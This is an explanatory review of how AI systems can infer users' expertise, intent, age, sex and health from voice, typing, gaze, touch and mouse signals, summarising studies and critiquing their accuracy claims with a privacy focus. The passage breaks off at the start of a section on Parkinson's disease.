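# Privacy Risks of Inferring Users' Expertise, Intent and Behavioural Profiles from Speech, Typing, Gaze, Touch and Gesture

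## What interaction signals are and what systems infer from them

Interaction signals are records of how a person uses a computer system, such as the pitch of their voice, the timing of their keystrokes, the position of their eyes, the pressure of their finger or the path of their hand. AI search engines and assistants need many of these signals to work. A voice assistant, for example, needs sound from a microphone. Systems can also use the same records for inference, which means estimating something a person has not stated from data about them. This might be how much they know about a subject, what they are trying to do, or traits such as age, health and mood. The privacy risk comes from inference, because asking a system a question does not mean agreeing to be assessed by it.

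*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces user modelling to the late 1970s, when a program called Grundy recommended novels by fitting each reader to a stereotype. Many early systems relied on forms and questionnaires, but people found these tedious or didn't want to answer, so designers turned to observing behaviour instead.

### What one session records

Suppose a user with a blood test result asks a phone aloud, "What does a potassium of 5.6 mean?" After the assistant answers, the user types "does lisinopril matter", naming a common blood pressure drug. The user then reads and scrolls, goes back up to one paragraph, stops there a while and puts the phone down.

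| Sensor | Content | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The words of the question | Pitch, pace, pauses, accent, voice quality, background noise |
| Keyboard | The words of the follow-up | The moment each key went down and came up; corrections |
| Touchscreen | The links and buttons the user chose | The finger's path, speed and pressure; pauses in scrolling |
| Camera or headset, if there is one | Deliberate commands, such as pointing | Where the eyes rest and for how long; how the head and hands move |

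The content here is revealing because it includes a lab value and a drug, but the user chose those words, while how they speak or type them is a by-product. Researchers call the properties of speech other than its words paralinguistic. They call the timing and rhythm of typing, as distinct from the text, keystroke dynamics.

Touch data is probably more detailed than most people suppose. W3C's *Pointer Events*, the web standard for how browsers report mouse, pen and finger input to a page, lets the page read the exact path of a movement, including intermediate points that the browser would otherwise merge. Where the hardware allows, the page can also read pressure, tilt and the size of the contact area. The standard's privacy section acknowledges that a site could use all this to infer a user's characteristics, build a profile or track a particular person, and gives the example of working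 out that someone relies on assistive technology. It adds that browser makers "may consider" an off switch or an opt-in. The standard shows that this data is available to sites, but it is not evidence that any given site uses it this way.

What a system can infer from a voice depends largely on whether its model receives the audio or only a transcript. According to *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), until about 2024 voice products built on language models transcribed the speech first and passed on only the text, and many still do. The language model in such a product never receives the pitch or the pauses, but newer models take in the sound itself. When Stewart and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcripts of children aged roughly 8 to 11, it estimated that more than half of them were over 13;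 with the audio of the same speech, it made that mistake on 11.6% of responses. Still, these general-purpose models rely heavily on words. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) cites a diagnostic study in which audio models fell to nearly chance level when only the tone of voice conveyed the answer.

### From a voice to an estimate

Classifiers built for the purpose infer more from a voice, and they follow much the same steps whatever the trait. *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for estimating traits from English speech, first converts every recording to 16,000 samples a second. It drops clips under three seconds because they are too short for a reliable estimate, and cuts the rest off at fifteen seconds. A four-second question about potassium would become a list of 64,000 numbers.

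Raw samples are of little use directly, so they are first turned into features. Feng and colleagues feed the samples into a large speech model, and their best results mostly come from Whisper, which OpenAI built to transcribe speech. They take a weighted average of the model's internal layers, pass it through a small additional network and average over time, which reduces the whole clip to one short list of numbers. They then use public datasets of recordings labelled with the speaker's age, sex or accent, and training adjusts the final layers until the lists of numbers match the labels. The trained system can then estimate these traits from a clip of a new speaker.

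The estimate's error varies widely by trait. The best single model identified the speaker's sex correctly 98% of the time. It identified age group correctly 69.5% of the time, with only three groups to choose from (under 30, 30 to 60, over 60). Its F1 score for emotion, which runs from 0 to 1 and here weights rare and common emotions equally, was about 0.42.

Accuracy also depends on labels and recording conditions. Burkhardt, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers*, estimated age with an average error of 7.1 to 10.8 years, depending on the dataset. In one of those datasets, the ages treated as correct came mostly from Wikipedia. When they trained only on telephone recordings and tested on three other collections, the error grew by four to five years on two of them and by one year on the third. Emotion also affected accuracy. On a set of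 acted emotional speech, the average error was 8.4 years, compared with 5.9 on its neutral clips alone, so a user frightened by a blood test may not sound much like the speakers in the training data.

In *The GDPR & Speech Data*, a joint paper by lawyers and speech engineers, Nautsch, Jasserand and colleagues (2019) observe that many different classifiers can use the same features from the middle step to infer age, sex, health, ethnicity or identity. This matters more for privacy than any of the percentages above, because a company that keeps the features for one purpose can later use them for another without recording anything new.

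### Expertise, intent and behavioural profile

A nurse and a worried patient could use the same words to ask about a potassium result of 5.6 and lisinopril, but they differ in expertise, which is how much a person knows about, or can do in, a particular subject. Intent is what the person is trying to find out or do in the current session, which here might be to learn whether the result is dangerous. A behavioural profile is a stored description of a person's lasting traits and habits, built from interaction over time.

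Estimates of intent go stale fastest, often within minutes. Intent is also the one thing every user would expect the system to estimate, since it can't answer a question without some idea of what the user wants. Intent can be half-formed; the patient may not know whether they want an explanation or a decision about calling a doctor. Designers commonly estimate intent from the words alone. *Search Arena* (2025) used a language model to sort prompts to AI search systems into nine categories, such as factual lookup, explanation and recommendation, by considering what the user was "trying to get"; the labelling cost about $20 in total. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) did something similar for real conversations with Microsoft's workplace assistant, classifying one randomly chosen prompt from each.

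Expertise lasts longer, but *A functionality taxonomy for document search engines* (2021) notes that a searcher's knowledge of a subject is likely to change while they read the answers. Knowing a subject also differs from knowing how to search, and *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome* (2015) therefore measures programmers' knowledge with explicit tests. Systems can find clues to expertise in content. Novice shoppers, according to research summarised in *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), go by brand and price, while experts look at what the product does. Behaviour can also be enough on its own. *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (2018) cites earlier work in which patterns of behaviour reliably indicated a searcher's knowledge even when the researchers ignored what the queries and documents were about. Users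 would expect this only up to a point. The patient might welcome a plainer answer and still be surprised that the system had judged their knowledge from their pauses in scrolling.

A user profile can stay accurate for years, or stay on file for years after it has stopped being accurate, and a system does not need one to answer a single question. Purificato and colleagues found that researchers now use "user model" and "user profile" interchangeably, for anything from momentary preferences to demographic details. They do separate short-term behaviour, such as clicks and views, from long-term behaviour, such as purchase history. This section uses "profile" in a narrower sense, for the long-term kind. Short-term estimates can also become a profile if a system stores them. An estimate that a user sounds tired describes one evening, but two hundred such estimates, stored with dates, start to describe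 the user's health.

Inferring someone's traits is different from identifying them. Telegraph operators could recognise a colleague by the rhythm of the Morse code, and *You Are as You Type* (Dehling, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes the modern version. Software measures how long each key stays down and the gaps between keys, builds a model of a person's typing during an enrolment phase, and compares later samples with it to check whether they come from the same person. This makes re-identification possible, meaning the linking of nameless data to whoever produced it. Estimating that a typist is over 60 needs no enrolment, only other people's labelled data. The difference also matters in law, where "biometric data" has its own definition. Feng and colleagues stress that their models do not recognise speakers, and call the privacy risks "different but not absent". In practice, identification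 and inference can use the same data. Dehling and colleagues note that researchers have used typing rhythm both to track people online and to derive their age and gender.

The other related problem is recovering the text itself, for example by working out what someone typed from the sound of the keys. Protecting this content can still leave the manner of speaking or typing intact. *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?* (2024) examines wearable badges that record at a low frequency to obscure the words while keeping turn-taking and intonation, the kind of signal that trait inference uses.

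### Why designers want these estimates

Forty-four researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, in November 2019 to discuss search as a conversation. Anand, Cavedon and colleagues (2020) edited the proceedings, *Conversational Search*. *Conversational Search for Learning Technologies* (Oviatt and Soulier, 2020), the summary from the working group on learning, makes a particularly clear case for richer user models.

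A keyboard system can already set a harder problem after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. With speech, a system can analyse sound and words together to estimate cognitive load, or how hard the person is having to think, and then suggest a break or an easier subtopic. Multimodal input, which combines two or more kinds of input such as speech and pen, is expected to provide better information about expertise. A novice in mathematics would get simpler concepts and fewer technical terms, and an expert would get the specialist vocabulary and more detail. The aim is to help people understand what they find and use it again.

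Their other argument concerns recognition errors. People pick the channel they think is least likely to fail, so they may speak a query but write out a surname or a string of digits. If the system misrecognises their speech, they can switch. A speech-only system forces them to repeat themselves, and they then over-articulate, which makes their speech less like the recogniser's training data and tends to produce more errors. Chang, Hauptmann and colleagues (2019) write more generally in *Report of 2017 NSF Workshop on Multimedia Challenges, Opportunities and Research Roadmaps* that overlapping signals make a system more robust and complementary signals often make it more accurate. Presumably the same holds when a system makes inferences about the user.

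These two benefits carry different privacy risks, which Oviatt and Soulier don't separate. A system can combine pen and voice to get a surname right without assessing the user. To adapt to a novice, it has to assess their expertise, but only in the subject at hand and perhaps only for the session, and it could ask them instead. Neither benefit requires a lasting profile. The report sets out a research agenda for the following five to ten years rather than presenting findings. Its claim about detecting expertise rests on a citation to a handbook chapter that Oviatt co-wrote, and Oviatt's experiments are separate from the report.

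Oviatt and Soulier warn, among other obstacles, that deeper behavioural models risk "privacy intrusions that must be addressed in advance", but they don't say how to address them. Chang and colleagues list privacy among the topics that the earlier two-day workshop had no time to cover.

### Reading an accuracy figure

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 50 of them have a movement disorder. A hypothetical classifier scores each person's scrolling and flags anyone who scores above a cutoff its designer chose. It flags 40 of the 50 people with a disorder and 95 of the 950 without one.

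| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disorder whom it flags | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| False positive rate: share of people without it whom it flags | 95 of 950 | 10% |
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged people who have it | 40 of 135 | 30% |
| Accuracy: share of everyone it gets right | 895 of 1,000 | 89.5% |
| Baseline: accuracy of flagging nobody | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |

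So a classifier that is "almost 90% accurate" is less accurate than a rule that ignores the data, and most of the people it flags are healthy. Still, a flagged person is about six times as likely to have the disorder as the average user, which might be enough for an advertiser or an insurer. The 95 healthy people it flags may never learn that they were mislabelled.

Lowering the cutoff would catch more of the 50 people with the disorder but also produce more false alarms. AUC, which doesn't depend on any one cutoff, is the chance that a randomly picked person with the disorder scores higher than a randomly picked person without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For this classifier it might be around 0.93. But AUC doesn't reflect how common the disorder is, which affects the positive predictive value. If half the users had the disorder, the same sensitivity and false positive rate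 would give a positive predictive value of 89% instead of 30%. Many experiments recruit equal numbers of people with and without a trait, so their results can look far better than what a product would achieve among ordinary users.

Age estimates in years also need to be compared with a baseline. In one test by Stewart and colleagues, on children aged 5 to 10, Gemini's average error was 1.5 years, while answering "7" for every child would have given an average error of only 1.1 years. Gemini's estimates still carried some signal, since they tended to be higher for older children. Error rates also depend on how refusals are counted. On six-second clips of the older children, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview wrongly said "over 13" in 42.5% of its valid answers. Counting each refusal or failed answer as "child" lowers the error rate to 14.7%, while counting each as "adult" raises it to 80.1%.

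### What different kinds of study can establish

In laboratory experiments, researchers can check their estimates against a knowledge test or a medical examination. These experiments show that an inference is possible under the conditions tested, usually with few people, set tasks and good sensors. Log studies cover huge numbers of people during ordinary activity, but researchers mostly lack such direct checks and have to rely on proxies, such as treating a certain kind of query as a sign that the person is ill.

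Tests of AI models show what a model can infer when prompted, but they don't establish whether any product uses it that way. The results also depend on the software around the model. For months, a client library used by Stewart and colleagues garbled audio before it reached Gemini, and the model returned confident age estimates averaging 36.8 years for children whose mean age was 7.4.

Only audits and company documents give direct evidence about deployed systems. An audit can detect data leaving a device or a product acting on an inference, but it can't show what happens to the data on a company's servers, so an audit that finds nothing proves little. A privacy policy states what a company reserves the right to do, which may be much more than it actually does. Surveys record what people say they expect and would mind, but people don't always act accordingly. Tests of safeguards cover only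 the attacks the testers tried. A defence that defeats an ordinary classifier may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and retrains the inference model against it.

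## Laboratory experiments on expertise and intent

Sharon Oviatt, who co-wrote the Dagstuhl argument for richer user models, has also run experiments directly relevant to it. Several use the Math Data Corpus, a set of recordings that *Multimodal learning analytics* (Oviatt, Cohen and Weibel, 2013) documented for other researchers to use. Students solved mathematics problems in small groups while synchronised microphones, cameras and digital pens recorded them.

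The corpus is small, with 18 teenagers and 12 sessions, according to Ochoa's *Multimodal Learning Analytics*, a set of slides on several such experiments. The students worked in groups of three, and each group met twice. They solved geometry and algebra problems at four levels, from easy to very hard. Human evaluators added points for right answers and deducted points for wrong ones, and the number of points depended on the problem's difficulty. The students' totals for each session determined who counted as its expert.

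An "expert" here is the best performer in a group of three teenagers. The same student might have come second in another group, and one group had no clear expert. The scoring does have the advantage of being based on what students could solve rather than what they said they knew.

### Pen strokes and hand movements

A digital pen records each stroke as a series of timed points, along with the pressure. Software can use this data to calculate how far the pen travelled, how long it took and how hard the student pressed, without reading what they wrote.

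Zhou, Hang and colleagues (2014), in *Combining empirical and machine learning techniques to predict math expertise*, tried to identify the dominant expert in each group from these features. Their best classifier was 70.8% accurate when it used every pen feature. They then used ordinary statistics to find which features, and which portions of the data, were most reliably associated with expertise. Accuracy rose to 83.3% with only those features. Oviatt, Hang and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Handwriting Signal Features Predict Domain Expertise*, compared three learning algorithms and reported 71% accuracy without statistical guidance and 79–92% with it.

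All of these percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 24 (17, 20, 19 and 22 correct), so the test may have been very small, with each correct answer adding about four percentage points. The guided scores will be too high if the classifier was tested on the same students whose data showed which features matter. Oviatt, Hang and colleagues say that guidance helped the classifier generalise to new data, which would be stronger evidence than the 92%.

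They explain the result in terms of energy: as students master a subject, they adapt the distance, pressure and duration of their strokes to spend less effort in total. This explanation is incomplete, because experts don't always write less. In *Written activity, representations and fluency as predictors of domain expertise in mathematics*, Oviatt and Cohen (2014) found that experts wrote more in total as problems got harder, while non-experts wrote less. Experts may save effort on easy problems and spend it on hard ones.

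Sriramulu, Lin and Oviatt (2019), in *Dynamic adaptive gesturing predicts domain expertise in mathematics*, found that experts gestured half as often as non-experts but made 62% more iconic gestures, which depict something, such as the outline of a triangle. The researchers think these gestures help people hold spatial information in memory while they work out what follows from it. Oviatt, Lin and Sriramulu (2021), in *I Know What You Know*, used fine-grained measurements of movement and found the same 50% reduction. Experts' individual hand movements also covered less distance, took less time and were slower. Experts hardly gestured on the easier problems and gestured more on the harder ones.

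These are group averages. Experts could move half as much as non-experts on average and still overlap with them heavily, so the 50% figure doesn't show how often a system would judge a particular student correctly. A system would also have to know how hard the problem was before it could infer anything from a still hand. Every problem in the corpus had a difficulty label, but a question to an assistant has none, and the same question may be easy for a nurse and hard for a patient.

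### Speech, calculators and the fastest writer

Ochoa's team tried a much wider range of measures on the Math Data Corpus. Some came from earlier research, some from common sense, and some from an approach that the slides label "Why not?". Software tracked the group's calculator in the video to determine which student it was pointing at. It also measured how much each student moved and how close their head was to the centre of the table. The team used the audio to count how often each student spoke and mentioned numbers or mathematical terms. The pen recorded the length, duration and pressure of strokes.

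The team first tried to predict whether a given student would solve a given problem, using 567 such cases. Five measures predicted the outcome. Using the calculator, mentioning numbers, saying commands and being the group's fastest writer raised the odds of success. Each extra speaking turn lowered them by about 7%, perhaps because students who knew the answer had less to discuss.

A model using these five measures was right in 68.8% of cases. About 70% of the cases were failures, so always predicting failure would have been about as accurate. However, the model identified 60.9% of the successes, all of which would be missed by always predicting failure, so the measures carried some information.

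Identifying the expert in a session worked better. After the team dropped the group with no clear expert, 30 cases remained, of which 10 were experts. Classifying anyone who used the calculator more than about 40% of the time as an expert correctly identified 8 of the 10 and wrongly flagged 4 of the 20 others. Choosing the fastest writer in each group also identified 8, with 2 false positives. Four problems were enough to reach most of that accuracy.

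The figure of 8 out of 10 is uncertain for two reasons. The ten expert cases come from five groups that each met twice, so they could represent as few as five different teenagers. The algorithm also searched dozens of measures for the one that best separated the 30 cases, and the team reported that measure's performance on the same 30 cases. With so many measures to choose from, one was likely to perform well partly by luck.

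The "fastest writer" is the student whose strokes take the least time on average, so short strokes count as fast even if the pen moves slowly. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that experts' hand movements are slower. The measure also compares each student with two others at the table, and that comparison isn't available when someone uses an assistant alone.

The speech measures might transfer more easily to assistants, since most already have a microphone. Oviatt and Cohen found that experts were less disfluent in both speech and writing, with fewer hesitations and false starts. A cleaned-up transcript would omit many of these. It would still allow counts of numbers and technical terms, but those measure content, and estimating expertise from the wording of prompts is a separate technique.

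Ochoa's slides also report a failed attempt with another set of recordings, of oral presentations. The team extracted facial features from video and postures from a depth camera, then compared the resulting estimates with human ratings of body language and eye contact. Accuracy was below 50%, which Ochoa attributed to the software and the human raters measuring different things.

### Knowledge level from eye movements

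Searching and reading are more like what people do with AI search than group mathematics is. When people read, their eyes jump between brief stops called fixations. Fixations tend to last longer on unfamiliar words because the eyes stay put until the reader has taken in the meaning, which is a reason to expect gaze to reflect knowledge.

Cole, Gwizdka and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring User Knowledge Level from Eye Movement Patterns*, recruited 40 students from biology-related programmes and analysed data from 38. Each student rated their knowledge of up to 409 genomics terms on a five-point scale from "no knowledge" to "can explain to others". The researchers expressed each student's ratings as a fraction of a hypothetical expert's score, then used clustering to sort the students into groups with low (8 students), intermediate (24) and high (6) knowledge. Because the students rated themselves,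 overconfident students could have been classed as more knowledgeable than they were.

The students then did four 15-minute search tasks in a database of biomedical abstracts while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second. Cole and colleagues grouped the fixations into stretches of reading along a line. For each stretch, they measured reading speed, the spacing of the fixations, the number of times the eyes went back, and how long fixations lasted beyond 113 milliseconds, which the researchers took as the minimum for getting a word's meaning. Neither the grouping nor the measurements required knowing what the text was about.

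Speed, spacing and fixation time all correlated with knowledge. The correlations look stronger than they are, because the main tests treat thousands of stretches of reading as separate observations although they came from only 38 students. Classification is a more practical test. A simple linear model put 18 of the 38 students in the right group, fewer than the 24 it would have got right by putting everyone in the intermediate group. The model did keep the extremes somewhat apart, as it placed none of the six most knowledgeable students in the low group.

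A second model, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, placed 37 of the 38 students correctly. But Cole and colleagues built both models from the same people they then classified. Each student also had a unique knowledge score, so the forest could have learned to recognise individual reading habits and return the matching score. The researchers describe the modelling as exploratory and acknowledge that the result "may therefore be somewhat misleading as a predictive model". If the forest did recognise individuals, the experiment is evidence that gaze can re-identify people, but much weaker evidence that gaze reveals the knowledge of someone the model has not seen.

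Language is also a complication, because fourteen of the students were not native English speakers and reading in a second language takes extra effort, however well the reader knows the subject. A system trained on such signals could mistake a nurse who reads English as a second language for a novice. Cole and colleagues also note that dyslexia, which they say affects about 5% of the population, may be associated with unusual eye movements, and that they did not screen for it.

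Sometimes it is unclear even whether a behaviour indicates more knowledge or less. Readers go back over text when it's difficult, but research cited by Cole and colleagues found that experts go back more often than non-experts. *Measuring learning during search* reports an experiment in which 30 people searched the web, and it judged their growth in knowledge by how close their vocabulary came to that of experts. The participants whose knowledge grew most read significantly less than the others and typed more sophisticated queries. A system that treated a lot of careful reading as a sign of learning would therefore have misjudged them.

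### Which question a reader has in mind

The evidence on intent is stronger, mainly because the researchers had more data and tested their models on new people and new texts. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) used eye-movement recordings of 180 adult native English speakers reading paragraphs from Guardian articles. Before each paragraph, the reader saw a question to answer from it. The 162 paragraphs had 486 questions in total, and 20 people read with each question in mind.

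Each paragraph had three possible questions, and the model had to identify which one the reader had seen. Two depended on the same part of the paragraph, so they were hard to tell apart by where the reader looked. The third depended on a different part.

| What the model had to tell apart | Chance | Better of two simple reading-time rules | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three questions | 33.0% | 34.2% | 49.3% |
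| Questions about different parts of the text | 55.3% | 55.1% | 70.9% |
| Questions about the same part | 49.9% | 51.1% | 57.3% |

The simple rules matched each question with the words the reader had spent the most time on. They barely beat chance, probably because one person's reading times over one paragraph are too noisy. The best model combined the text with the full sequence of fixations, and it relied much more on the order in which the reader looked at words than on other details of each fixation. It outperformed the alternatives for new readers, new texts, and both together. This is a much harder test than the one in Cole and colleagues' study, and the result is correspondingly more modest, since the model still picked the wrong question about half the time.

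The model was better at inferring people's purpose when they lingered on the relevant part of the text and moved quickly through the rest, and when they understood the text better. Efficient readers therefore reveal more of their purpose than people who read everything with equal care.

Hadar and colleagues also had language models try to write out the reader's question from gaze data, with no list to choose from. When the training data included the same paragraph and its possible questions, the models wrote clearly better questions than they did without gaze. Their questions were considerably worse on new paragraphs, although gaze still helped on most measures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, did poorly when given raw gaze data without examples, but improved on familiar paragraphs once the prompt included ten examples.

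An assistant usually knows what the user asked, but gaze could also reveal a question they didn't ask. A patient who asks what a potassium of 5.6 means, then skips to the sentence about heart rhythm and keeps looking at it, may be revealing a fear they chose not to mention. Inferring that fear is harder than choosing among three known questions, because the patient's possible worries don't form a fixed list.

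Few ordinary computers have eye trackers, but any web page can track the mouse. Experimenters who used signs of attention, including cursor movement, to rank query suggestions produced better suggestions than a commercial search engine that ignored attention. This is indirect evidence about intent, because a suggestion can suit someone even if the system has misjudged why they are searching. Researchers have also tried to infer age and sex from cursor movement.

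### An assistant that follows the reader's eyes

The studies so far test whether an estimate is correct. Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, also tested whether the estimate helps the user. They built an assistant around smart glasses that film what the wearer sees and track their gaze. Every half second, the system sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an image with a dot at the point of gaze, and the model recorded the word or object under the dot. When the person finished reading, the same model searched this timed list for signs of difficulty, such as repeated looks, returns to earlier sentences and skipped text. A voice assistant then used the analysis to offer help.

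The list alone is quite revealing. In one example, the analysis records six looks at the word "Superdeterminism", times each one to the second, and notes brief glances away from the text. The model worked from a prompt in which the researchers described what to look for, and had not been trained on labelled eye movements.

Thirty-six people used both this assistant and a version without gaze, reading a different short passage with each. The version without gaze also guessed what a reader might have found difficult, but from the text alone. The comparison therefore isolates what gaze added, but may understate the difference from an ordinary chatbot.

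People remembered more facts with the gaze-aware assistant, answering 104 of 108 recall questions correctly (96.3%) compared with 96 (88.9%) without gaze. Each passage had only three recall questions. Participants also scored slightly higher with gaze on explaining terms and applying ideas to new situations, but these differences could easily be due to chance. They needed fewer words to get help with gaze, 57 on average compared with 83.

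Participants rated the gaze-based analysis of their reading as more accurate than the text-only one, at 5.5 out of 7 against 4.3, and as more personal. I would be a little careful with these ratings, because an analysis full of times and exact words may feel accurate whether or not it has identified what the reader failed to understand. One participant had wondered whether the system was "just listing random things" but trusted it because it was more specific. When participants later saw the two kinds of analysis side by side, 23 preferred the gaze-based one and 13 the other. If they had chosen by tossing coins, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

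Several participants described clear mistakes. The system treated rereading as confusion when they were checking or connecting ideas, and one said the reread parts were "the parts I understood the best". Another had skimmed a passage because the topic was familiar, and the assistant inferred that they needed more help. Danry and colleagues suspect that their prompt made this worse by telling the model to look for struggles. Their assistant hedged its guesses and checked them with the user, which gave people a chance to correct it that they would not have if a system silently stored the same guesses.

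The short passages may have hidden some of the benefit of gaze data. Recall was already close to 90% without gaze, which left little room to improve, and an assistant can cover most of a short text without data on where the reader got stuck. In a long document it would have to choose what to cover, so gaze might help more, but the experiment didn't test this. Difficulty had a similar effect. On the harder passages, people no longer rated the gaze-based analysis as more accurate, probably because both versions pointed to the same obviously difficult terms.

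### What everyday use would require

These results would carry over to ordinary assistants only if a system worked on people it had no labelled data about. Hadar and colleagues tested this directly for intent. The evidence for expertise is much weaker, mainly because so few people were studied, which better algorithms can't fix. Much of it comes from 18 teenagers doing one school subject, and it doesn't show that a short pen stroke or a still hand would also identify someone who knows about medicines or tax.

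The system would also need an absolute scale of expertise. In the Math Data Corpus, the best of three people counts as an expert, but whether an assistant should explain what potassium does depends on whether this user already understands it. The system could compare the user with thousands of others, but it would then have to separate knowledge from everything else that varies between users, such as age, tiredness, native language, and screen size.

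Expertise and intent are easier to infer when researchers set the task. In the laboratory, people had a known goal and a fixed amount of time, and the researchers knew which text was on the screen or which problem was on the table. At home, a user might pause for a long time because they are thinking hard or because something has interrupted them. Sensors are a further obstacle outside the laboratory for gaze and pen, but much less so for speech and touch.

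Adding more signals may help less than Oviatt and Soulier expected. In Ochoa's experiment, pen, video and audio measures each helped predict who would solve a problem, but a single pen measure was best at identifying the expert. Danry and colleagues probably made the cleanest comparison, in which adding gaze to the text improved recall by eight answers out of 108 and had no clear effect on deeper understanding.

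Everyday use has one advantage over laboratory experiments, because a system can observe someone for much longer. A guess that is right 49% of the time when chance is 33% isn't very useful for one paragraph, but an assistant might watch someone read hundreds of them. Random errors would then tend to cancel out, and a weak signal about a lasting trait such as expertise could become fairly reliable. More data would not correct consistent errors, though. If someone always rereads the parts they understand best, a system that treats rereading as a sign of confusion would become more certain that they are confused.

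To deal with this, Danry and colleagues suggest that the assistant gradually learn each user's prior knowledge, style of looking and typical difficulties. That might well reduce the errors, but it would turn a temporary estimate of where someone got stuck into a behavioural profile.

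## Experiments on age, sex, emotion and health

A behavioural profile can also contain facts that have little to do with the user's request, such as their age, sex or health. In *My Mouse, My Rules*, Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021) tested how well a website could estimate age and sex from mouse movements on a page of search results.

### Four seconds of mouse movement

The researchers saved copies of Google results pages for 150 popular queries and added a script that recorded the cursor's position every 150 milliseconds while it moved. They paid crowdworkers $0.20 each and asked them to imagine shopping for a present. Each person looked at one results page, clicked what they would normally choose, and then stated their gender and age group. Nobody could take part twice. The researchers dropped anyone who withheld these details or barely moved the mouse, which left 1,467 sessions. The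 average session contained only 25 cursor positions, or about four seconds of movement.

They then trained a small neural network on 90% of the sessions and tested it on the rest, about 147 people. The network, whose code takes up five lines, received only the positions and their times. Its task was to classify each person as 18–35 or 36–66, and as male or female. For comparison, they rebuilt earlier studies' random forest, which used 52 hand-designed measures of the movement, such as speed and acceleration.

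| Model | Input | AUC for age group | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Positions and times | 0.712 | 0.650 |
| Random forest | 52 designed measures | 0.528 | 0.489 |
| Guessing | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Given one person from each age group, the network would rank them correctly about 71% of the time. Because the test included so few people, both of the network's scores have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09.

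A website couldn't conclude much about a particular visitor from this. The estimate might still be useful to an advertiser because, as Leiva and colleagues note, marketers care more about sorting customers into groups than about anyone's exact age. A site with regular visitors could also collect far more than four seconds of data on each. But everyone in the experiment used a mouse, so the result may not apply to touchpads or phones.

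Age was probably easier to estimate than sex because ageing affects movement directly. In research that Leiva and colleagues cite, older people took longer to move the mouse, made more small corrections on the way and missed the target more often. Other researchers have found that men and women differ in the distance and timing of their cursor movements, but the reason is less clear.

### Why earlier scores were higher

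Earlier studies of mouse movements reported better results, but Leiva and colleagues suspect that some of them suffered from information leakage. Yamauchi and Bowman, for example, recorded each participant several times and divided the recordings at random between training and testing. If nine of a woman's ten recordings went into training, the model could classify the tenth correctly by recognising her unusually jerky movements. The random forest in Cole and colleagues' gaze experiment may have recognised individual readers in a similar way. Using one session per person prevents this kind of leakage.

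*Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey of typing research, describes another experiment that Leiva and colleagues suspect of leakage. Pentel tried to predict age and sex from typing and mouse data from six sources. The best F1 score from typing was 0.73 for each trait. The mouse scores were higher, which the survey attributes to the larger number of mouse samples. If many of those samples came from the same people, they would also have made any leakage worse.

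Leakage can't explain everything, though. Kratky and Chuda used different people for training and testing and still reported better results, although they couldn't confirm their visitors' age and sex. They also had several days of data on each person, so the random forest in the 2021 experiment may have failed partly because four seconds is too short to measure someone's typical speed or acceleration.

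### Age from typing, touch and handwriting

Estimates of age improve considerably with much more data per person. In *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability*, Moon, Huh and colleagues (2025) gave 177 healthy adults in South Korea a phone keyboard that recorded when they pressed and released each key, and what type of key it was, such as a letter or delete. They used it in daily life for an average of 25 weeks. Younger people typed faster, more often and more regularly than older people.

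The best model's age estimates were off by 3.6 years on average for people whose data it had not trained on. The researchers balanced their data across four age groups, from under 30 to the fifties, so always guessing the middle of the range would have given an average error of about ten years. The model's true error may be somewhat larger than 3.6 years, because the researchers tuned its settings in the same cross-validation they used to measure the error. The study included only 52 participants aged 30 or over, and nobody older than 58.

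Typing between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. seemed to reveal the most about age. The model may therefore have learned partly from who uses their phone late at night, as well as from how ageing affects finger movement. The privacy risk is much the same either way, but the model might underestimate the age of a 55-year-old nurse who works nights.

The timing of screen touches may reveal information about age and health even without a keyboard. The review *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* describes a study by Ceolini and colleagues in which an Android app logged the time of every touch on the screen to the millisecond. A model used these logs to estimate a "behavioral age", which the researchers propose as a marker of healthy or pathological ageing. If the marker is valid, an estimate well above someone's real age would reveal something about their health.

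Children should differ from adults more clearly than 30-year-olds do from 40-year-olds, because children are still developing control of their hands. In *Prediction of Grade, Gender, and Academic Performance of Children and Teenagers*, Iste, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) studied this development in about 50 Japanese pupils from each of nine school grades. The pupils wrote with digital pens on tablets that recorded the pen 480 times a second. The researchers split each stroke into overlapping pulses of speed, each representing one command from the brain to the muscles. Fewer pulses are enough to describe older children's strokes accurately.

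Measures from the pulse model helped to tell the elementary grades apart, but not the three junior high grades. Simple averages of speed, pressure and tilt mostly just separated elementary pupils from junior high pupils. Pupils in different grades also did different exercises, which may explain some of the apparent development. The experiment used a pen and included no adults, so it is only indirect evidence that a phone could tell from swipes that a user is a child.

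Iste and colleagues used the same measures to estimate sex and school performance. They identified sex correctly for 65% of pupils, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common one, with an AUC of 0.725. Their best model was 63% accurate at predicting whether a pupil got perfect scores on more than 45% of exercises, compared with a baseline of 53%. They warn that handwriting depends on schooling and personal habits as well as demographic traits. These correlations are real in this group, but they have no known physical cause, so there is less reason to expect them to hold in another country or school system.

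### Parkinson's disease in the typing hand

The clearest physical link between health and typing is in Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slowness. The review *Motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease* describes how patients' finger taps become slower, smaller and less rhythmic. These changes affect how long a key stays down and how long the finger takes to reach the next one, whatever the person is typing.

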